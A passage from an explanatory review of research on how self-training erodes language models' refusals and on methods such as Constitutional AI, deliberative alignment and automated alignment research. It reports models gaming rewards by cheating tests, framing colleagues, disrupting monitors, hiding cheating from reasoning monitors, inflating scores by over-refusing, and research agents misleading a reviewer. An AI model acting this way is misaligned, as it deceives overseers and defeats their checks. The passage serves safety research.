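Refusals can also weaken without any retraining. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B notes from its earlier programming work, its refusal rate on the malicious-code requests fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent. Similarly, *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to use a coding tool on hard problems mostly stopped doing so once its prompt contained a record of easy problems. A developer can delete such notes, but changes to the model's parameters persist.

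### Models that had more safety to lose

The Base and Coder models in the Absolute Zero results had received little safety training, which is why their safe rates started at only 55 to 82 percent, so part of the decline may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to comply. HEx-PHI grades answers from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything except a 5, meaning full compliance, as safe. A model that tries to help with a dangerous request but gives a muddled answer therefore counts as safe, and it may stop counting as safe once it learns to answer better. Greater skill can't explain the results on RedCode-Gen, where only a clear refusal counts as safe.

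Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoided the problem by starting from instruction-tuned models, which initially refused 96 to 99 percent of 520 harmful requests. They trained the models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, which improves a model's mathematics using self-generated problems. Refusal rates fell to about 70 to 75 percent, dropping 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps. With EVOL-RL, Qwen3-4B went from 99.0 to 69.9 percent, Gemma-2-2B from 98.7 to 75.4 and Llama-3.2-1B from 96.2 to 72.1. When they continued training Gemma-2-2B for 5,000 steps, its refusal rate fell to 61.2 percent.

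So models with effective safety training also lose much of it. These models are all small, though, and only AgentGen's retrained model is much larger.

### What running the code leaves open

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a computer executes every program, so the rollouts are grounded. The rewards are close to the grounded ones in the earlier self-play experiments, except that the proposer earns nothing for tasks the solver never gets right, and wrong answers and formatting errors are penalized.

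None of these rewards is for refusing, so a model that refuses to write malware gets no more reward than one that agrees to. The interpreter can correct the model's predictions about what a program will print, but its output gives no information about whether someone should have the program.

Zhao and colleagues found that their version of Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning. They termed this an "uh-oh moment" and called for work on safety-aware training.

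But a reward that doesn't depend on refusals doesn't reinforce dropping them either. If coding practice still reduces refusals, the obvious explanation is that the same parameters produce both code and refusals, so training on one changes the other.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that this erosion can be small. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks set by people, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Across five collections of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after training. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that had learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning.

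The average result for reinforcement learning combines models whose safety changed in opposite directions. On the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful answers fell sharply in models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had answered 63 percent of the prompts harmfully before this training. The share rose by 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points in the three models that started from instruction-tuned versions. The four smaller collections show no consistent change. Reinforcement learning on checked answers therefore seems to erode safety much less than supervised fine-tuning does, but the claim that it leaves safety unchanged is slightly too strong for the models with the most safety training.

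Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. Let g be the chance that a way of answering a prompt earns the reward, s the chance that it is safe, and β the weight of the KL penalty. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each way of answering by w = e^(g/β) and rescales. The safe rate then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E(w)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

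The penalty protects very little if complying and reward are related. Cho and colleagues report a penalty weight, β, of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. If complying raised the chance of a reward by 0.01, the odds of complying would grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The theory also treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on a harmful prompt that never appears in training, where no answer is rewarded. It leaves out the spillover through shared parameters that the other experiments seem to show.

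The contrast with Liu and colleagues could have several causes. Their published training objectives include no KL penalty, and their models trained on self-generated tasks. Cho and colleagues also stopped their training runs early. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time.

### Self-distillation with harmless cues

In the self-play experiments, the model practiced on coding or mathematics and never saw a dangerous request in training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on dangerous requests that the models refused, and most of the refusals still disappeared.

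They used self-distillation, with a short cue as the teacher's hint. The two common versions differ in who writes the answer.

1. In on-policy self-distillation, the version used for the search agents, the student writes the answer without the cue.
2. In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes the answer with the cue in view. The student then learns to give the same probabilities without the cue.

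With x for the prompt, f for the cue and y for the answer, the losses are

on-policy: sum over tokens of D( π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, f, y so far) ), with y written without f

off-policy: sum over tokens of D( π(· | x, f, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, y so far) ), with y written with f

The procedure is recursive because the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

The training set consisted of 20 prompts on topics such as weapons, violence, theft, hacking and self-harm. The two main models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, initially responded to every prompt with a refusal or a safe answer. Two of the cues were "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests, and "Excellent". The control was "Do not help with my request". Before training, adding either harmless cue to a prompt left the models' refusal rate about the same or raised it.

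Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that includes none of the training prompts. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3. The owl cue raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 percent. On-policy training had smaller effects. Compliance was 47 to 57 percent after "Excellent" and 73 percent for Qwen3 after the owl cue. The control cue left compliance about the same or lowered it.

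The safety training eroded after very few updates. In the off-policy run, Qwen3 made six passes over 20 prompts, with one update per prompt, for a total of 120 updates. The reported compliance rates are peak values because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest compliance on a separate set of questions. They also used higher learning rates for off-policy training, which may account for part of its larger effect.

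Accuracy on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only those skills would not have noticed the loss of refusals. With much longer training, the models eventually collapsed into nonsense, such as repeating the cue, but the researchers excluded any checkpoint with more than 5 percent broken answers. The loss of refusals therefore came while the text was still fluent, before the kind of collapse described in earlier sections.

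### Simulated users, model size and mixed prompts

A fixed cue is artificial, so the researchers also had another language model play a user who reacted to each answer. One simulated user was an enthusiastic learner, and the other cared about practical usefulness. The researchers instructed both to be positive and to accept refusals. In the first rounds of on-policy training, the simulated users praised the model for refusing, yet its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent. In the off-policy version, the user stated a style preference before the answer, and compliance reached 64 percent.

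The on-policy user had to respond positively to whatever the model wrote. Once the model began giving some unsafe answers, the user praised those too, so only the first rounds show the effect of praising refusals. A real user who likes most answers would produce a similar record.

Larger models were affected more. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters off-policy with the cue "Excellent". The smallest became slightly safer, but the increase in compliance grew with model size, reaching 64 percentage points for the largest. Small models started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse. Another possible reason, suggested by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, so the cue gives the student a stronger signal.

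Replacing some of the harmful prompts with ordinary ones, such as a question about leap years, did not reliably help. With only 5 harmful prompts out of 20, off-policy training still raised compliance to 72 percent for Qwen3 and 90 percent for Phi-4. On-policy training raised it to 75 percent for Phi-4 but lowered it to 14 percent for Qwen3. The paper reports that mixing weakened the effect, but Phi-4 trained on-policy with a half-and-half mixture reached 98 percent compliance, far above its result with harmful prompts alone. The training settings differed, so the mixture may not be the reason.

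Training only on certain harmless prompts can also erode safety training, although randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect in the researchers' early trials. Checking that each training prompt looks harmless is therefore not enough to prevent it.

### Why the teacher has to change

Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the original models directly on the 20 safe answers, and it didn't rise when they used self-distillation with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. It rose only when the teacher changed along with the student.

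Even a small effect could compound if the teacher changes during training. Suppose a model begins 1 percent of its answers to some request with something other than a refusal, and the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.1. With a frozen teacher, the student can reach about 1.1 percent and no further. With a changing teacher, the cue multiplies the odds by 1.1 again in every round, so the share reaches about 50 percent after 48 rounds and 99 percent after 96. The small grader bias in the earlier example grew into a strong habit through the same compounding.

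The measurements partly fit this account. The trained model moved steadily away from the original, and the KL divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Those tokens strongly affect whether the model refuses, since an answer that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

But the calculation assumes that the cue favors compliance from the start, whereas the untrained models complied no more often with the cue than without it. The first rounds may have changed only how refusals began. That could weaken the link between the usual opening words and the refusal that follows, and so make compliance easier, though nobody has tested this step directly.

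### Forgetting, drift or a habit of helping

The experiments suggest three explanations. One is forgetting, in which practice at coding overwrites the training that produced refusals because nothing in the new data exercises them. This fits self-play well, since Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions Absolute Zero generated. When they fine-tuned the 7B Coder model on the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after self-play. They take this as a sign that optimization pressure is to blame, but both versions optimize the model for coding. The comparison shows more clearly that the type of training matters, with fine-tuning reducing safety more than reinforcement learning, as Cho and colleagues also found.

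Forgetting is a poor explanation for the loss of safe behavior in the self-distillation results. Those models were trained on dangerous requests, and at first they wrote only refusals or other safe answers, so the training covered the behavior they lost. Fine-tuning on the same answers preserved that behavior.

Drift is a better explanation there. Each update changes the model slightly, and nothing pulls it back to the original. This accounts for the role of the changing teacher and perhaps for the gradual decline in self-play, but it doesn't explain the direction of the change. A model that refuses 99 percent of requests can hardly change except by refusing less. Phi-4 and Qwen3, however, started at 26 and 31 percent compliance on SORRY-Bench, so they could have moved either way, and with both harmless cues they became more compliant.

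Pressure toward helpfulness would explain why models drift toward compliance. Nearly every training task rewards an attempt and none rewards declining, so a model may learn to attempt whatever it is asked. Shao and colleagues suspect that repeated feedback strengthens a preference for reaching goals and pleasing users. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems made models more compliant overall, and that their reasoning often played down how harmful a request was. The sharp fall on RedCode-Gen also fits this explanation, because those requests look most like the coding tasks that earned rewards. But it is hard to see how "I like Owls" would push a model to be more helpful.

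The causes may differ between the two kinds of training, or they may work together. Developers could separate the causes by repeating one self-play run with a single change each time. Adding examples of refusals would counter forgetting, and penalizing movement away from the original model would counter drift. Adding tasks where the right answer is to decline, such as programs with missing inputs, would counter the habit of always attempting an answer.

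### Keeping refusals in place

The simplest remedy is to repeat some safety training afterwards. Shao and colleagues trained an Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer was safer. The share of its HarmBench answers that were safe rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, compared with 64.0 percent before self-training. That recovers 13 of the 18 safe answers lost, too few to measure the effect precisely. The method also needs human-supervised data, which self-play was meant to avoid. *Self-Jailbreaking* had more success with a small amount of training on how to reason about safety, which largely countered the problem without reducing reasoning skill.

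Liu and colleagues tried to protect refusals during self-training instead. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity into many separate features. With 1,429 harmful prompts, they identified the features that contributed most to refusals, which made up 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the total. They call this set the safety circuit. Their training then maximizes

skill objective − λ × (change in the circuit's activity since the start)

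so the rest of the model can change freely.

With this penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95 percent in all three models, and skill improved about as much as without it. After 500 steps, Gemma-2-9B refused 98.5 percent of harmful requests with the penalty and 69.9 percent without it, with skill scores of 64.6 and 64.7 respectively. Gemma-2-2B, trained with the penalty for 5,000 steps, still refused 95.8 percent. A more conventional remedy, a separate reward model that penalized unsafe answers, only slowed the decline in refusals and reduced the gain in skill.

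These results are strong, but the paper has inconsistencies. It gives the weight λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because in the paper's own test, Llama's refusal rate was only about 90 percent at a weight of 0.5. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate without the penalty also matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

The remedy can also make the model refuse harmless requests. At a weight of 0.8, it refused up to 18 percent of them. A model can easily reach a high refusal rate on harmful requests if it also refuses ordinary ones, so developers should look at both rates together.

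Another doubt is whether preserving the circuit is enough to preserve refusals. When Liu and colleagues switched it off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while changing the same number of random features had little effect. The circuit matters, but other parts of the model must also produce refusals, since about half remained without it. Liu and colleagues also identify the circuit only once, before self-training, and assume that it keeps its role. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced refusal circuits through safety training and found that they were neither unique nor stable. If the same is true during self-training, a model's refusals could come to depend on something else while the original circuit's activity stays unchanged, and developers would have to locate the circuit again as training goes on.

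## Self-generated data used to improve a model's conduct

In the self-distillation experiments, hints such as "Excellent" made models less safe, although nobody intended that. Developers can also deliberately choose the hint, filter or reward to improve a model's conduct. The model still writes much of the training text, but something outside the model has to mark some of it as better. Developers have used written principles, company policies, software tests, users' replies and public benchmarks for this.

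### Rewriting answers by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels showing which answers were harmful. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. The first stage works as follows:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer.
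2. An instruction based on a written principle asks the model to criticize its answer, for example by pointing out anything dangerous or illegal.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer.
4. The model goes through steps 2 and 3 four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. A model that has had only pretraining learns to give the revised answers, through supervised fine-tuning.

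In the paper's example, someone asks for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and finally revises its answer to advise against it. The training data leaves out the principle and the critique, so the new model learns to give the revised answer immediately. The researchers include revisions from all four rounds without filtering them. To keep the new model useful, they also train it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

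In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both along with a principle and chooses the less harmful answer. A preference model learns to score answers from these choices and from people's choices of the more helpful answer to other prompts. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards.

When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, and training on those choices led to extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited its stated probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. A preference model learns to separate the scores of two answers by

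ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the first is better. A probability of 0.99 calls for a gap of 4.6 and a probability of 0.6 for a gap of only 0.4, so the limit keeps any one comparison from having a large effect.

Crowdworkers judged the finished model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its refusals instead of evading the question. After only the first stage of training, it was more harmful than the model trained on human labels.

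In the biography experiment, a model's own unchecked answers didn't help because the model lacked the facts. Here, the model could apparently already recognize harm. On an earlier set of 221 comparisons, models picked the better answer well over 90 percent of the time. The principles got the model to use this ability while writing, and the critiques mattered less. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers, and asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

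People still wrote the principles, the sample critiques and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and they judged helpfulness. The model applied the principles, which the researchers had chosen fairly unsystematically. The principles didn't cover tone well. With too much training, the model became harsh, or it told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its answers to harmful prompts. That phrase, like the goblins, was a verbal habit that a reward had encouraged. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

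### Learning a policy by reasoning about it

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to reasoning models. OpenAI teaches its o-series models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about that text before answering, whereas a model trained by Constitutional AI learns from finished answers.

To create the examples, a model with the relevant policy in its prompt writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then answers. A judge model, also given the policy, filters the results. The model then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to recall the rules itself. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores new answers against the policy. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, compares this stage to training on human feedback with an AI in place of the human raters. OpenAI reports that its models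 learned to follow the policies very precisely.

The first stage of OpenAI's method is close to off-policy self-distillation with the safety policy as the hint. A safety policy is more like "Do not help with my request", the hint that preserved refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, than like "Excellent". OpenAI's method also has a filter, which those experiments lacked.

The outside standard is a policy that people wrote and an AI judge applied. The policy may not cover every situation, and the judge can overlook violations. A model may also keep some of its earlier tendencies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in such models to their base models. If those tendencies remain, later training on other tasks could bring them back, so developers should repeat their safety tests after each later stage.

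### Rewarding a model that cheats its tests

Software tests are also an outside standard, and a computer can apply them without a judge's opinions, but training on test results can damage a model's conduct. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes models that trained in real coding environments and learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. These models then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment.

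In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They gave the models programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. The models earned 4 points for passing the tests, even if the program didn't solve the problem, and 1 point for correctly formatted reasoning.

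The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In the first, the prompt described the loopholes and included a request not to use them. In the second, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them.

With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in two of the six tests of broader conduct, and their overall rate of misbehavior.

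| Model trained on the documents | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall rates match a plain average of the six tests. In the first run, the model behaved very badly when the test involved framing a colleague and fairly normally in the other five tests. The six rates add up to 77 points, of which framing a colleague accounts for 65, and the other five tests average only 2.4 percent.

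Other results also make the link between cheating and broader misconduct less clear. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than a comparison model trained in the same environment without the loopholes, but the difference was uncertain for Olmo 7B, whose comparison model had also become slightly worse. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone raised the overall rate of misconduct before any reinforcement learning. When both versions were accidentally combined, the largest model's rate fell. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models consistently cheated but did not consistently become misaligned.

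One possible reason for the spread is that the first version's prompt forbade cheating, so rewarding cheating also rewarded disobedience. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second version had no such prohibition. Inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy, tells the model during training that it may use the loopholes, so that using them is no longer disobedient.

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes, as in the comparison runs. A KL penalty seems less reliable. With a higher penalty, Olmo 32B more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning, so monitoring only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

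These rollouts were grounded in tests, but the tests checked only whether a program passed, not how it passed. Training here rewarded misconduct, whereas the reward in the self-play experiments ignored refusals.

Developers may not notice such problems before a release. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe in its models. It has since added tests that target the behavior, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. The company found no single cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and it suspects that updated training environments caused the decline.

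### A user's next message as the hint

A user's reply often shows what was wrong with an answer, even if the user never clicks a rating button. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply as the hint in self-distillation. Suppose someone asks for an email and then wants it rewritten in a formal tone. The model reads this second message and calculates how probable each token of its first draft would have been if it had seen the message beforehand. The training signal for each token is

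ln( probability with the reply / probability without it )

If the probability of "Hey" drops from 0.30 to 0.03, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in such emails. If another word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the signal is +0.7. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

The main experiment used 14,000 real conversations from a collection selected for messages that contain feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the model in training supplied only the probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where higher is better:

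| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they don't come from copying the logged answers. The method raised the AlpacaEval score of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.9 to 46.1, while ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers lowered it to 18.9. Many of those answers were poor examples, since users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

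In further experiments with simulated users, a model learned a user's preferred writing style within about 50 exchanges and reversed it when the preference changed. One simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", so the method can probably reduce at least this superficial kind of flattery.

The outside standard is the user's next message, which the model itself interprets, and nobody checks whether the user is right. If a user wrongly disputes a correct answer and the model gives in after reading the objection, training will make the model less likely to give the correct answer even before anyone objects. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior. Their benchmarks don't include harmful requests.

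Abdel Sadek and colleagues modeled their simulated-user experiment on this work and found that compliance with harmful requests rose. In both studies, the teacher changes along with the student. The conversations in the earlier work were mostly ordinary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training on selected harmless prompts may be more relevant to it. In the on-policy version of that training, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31 to 53 percent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 70 percent for Phi-4.

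To find these prompts, they estimated how much a training step on each one would increase the model's preference for unsafe answers. Developers could use the same calculation to remove risky prompts, but they would first need some examples of unsafe answers.

### What automated researchers chose

AI agents can now do some of the work of designing these methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again.

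The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. It was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40

while the ordinary average would be 0.57. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero.

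The rules prohibited training on answers from the agents or any stronger model. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 74 percent used the model's own text in training, usually along with templates and public data. The winning methods for sycophancy and deception both trained the model toward its own outputs.

For sycophancy, the agents mostly trained a model to answer as it would have without pressure from the user. One recipe in their shared notes shows a frozen copy of the model the question alone, while the student sees the question together with the user's mistaken opinion. Training then lowers

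D( π(· | question and opinion, y so far) ‖ π₀(· | question, y so far) )

where y is the student's answer and π₀ the frozen copy. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the teacher sees the user's message and the student doesn't, so training draws the model toward what the user wants. Here only the student sees the user's opinion, so the model learns to disregard it. The winning method also improved the teacher by shifting its internal activity away from sycophancy.

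Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for sycophancy methods with fewer tools.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own text | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term toward a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

With fine-tuning alone, access to the model's own text gave no advantage over public data. Most of the improvement came from how the model trained on its outputs. Each row is a single search, so the small difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

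In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher model an expert's example as a hint. The teacher stayed closer to the original model (KL divergence of 0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the examples did (1.26). Students trained with this teacher also lost fewer of their old skills. Staying close to the original model may also help preserve skills when the aim is to change conduct.

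The winning method for reducing deception also trained the model to give its normal answer under pressure, for example when a user offered a tip for a pleasing reply. Other training examples taught the model to correct a false statement. The agents paired these with otherwise identical examples containing a true statement, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

This method closed 82 percent of the gap, but it used the model's own answers as the standard of honesty. A model that believes something false would learn to repeat it more firmly. A similar proposal by a human researcher reduced this risk by keeping only facts on which the model's answers matched those given for a set of science questions.

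### What the benchmarks missed

For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

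The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These models passed the skill check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the runs were independent and there was no effect, scores would fall in all ten only about once in a thousand times, so the loss is probably real.

The benchmarks also overstated some of the improvement. In an audit, another language model invented new scenarios over several turns and rated the worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. The deception score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28 percent of the way to 1, compared with 82 percent on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the way to 1.

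Agents could also raise their scores by making a model refuse more. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, with ten kinds of failure scored together, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 21.6. Excessive refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

Another test shows that the model's own text isn't always necessary. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set it found had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on it scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

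In all these searches, people chose the failures and the measurements, and programs and judge models did the scoring. A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Failures that no benchmark measures are harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't aligned. Chen and colleagues studied failures that researchers can already measure, which makes such errors less likely. They did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training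 that weakened refusals in the self-play experiments.
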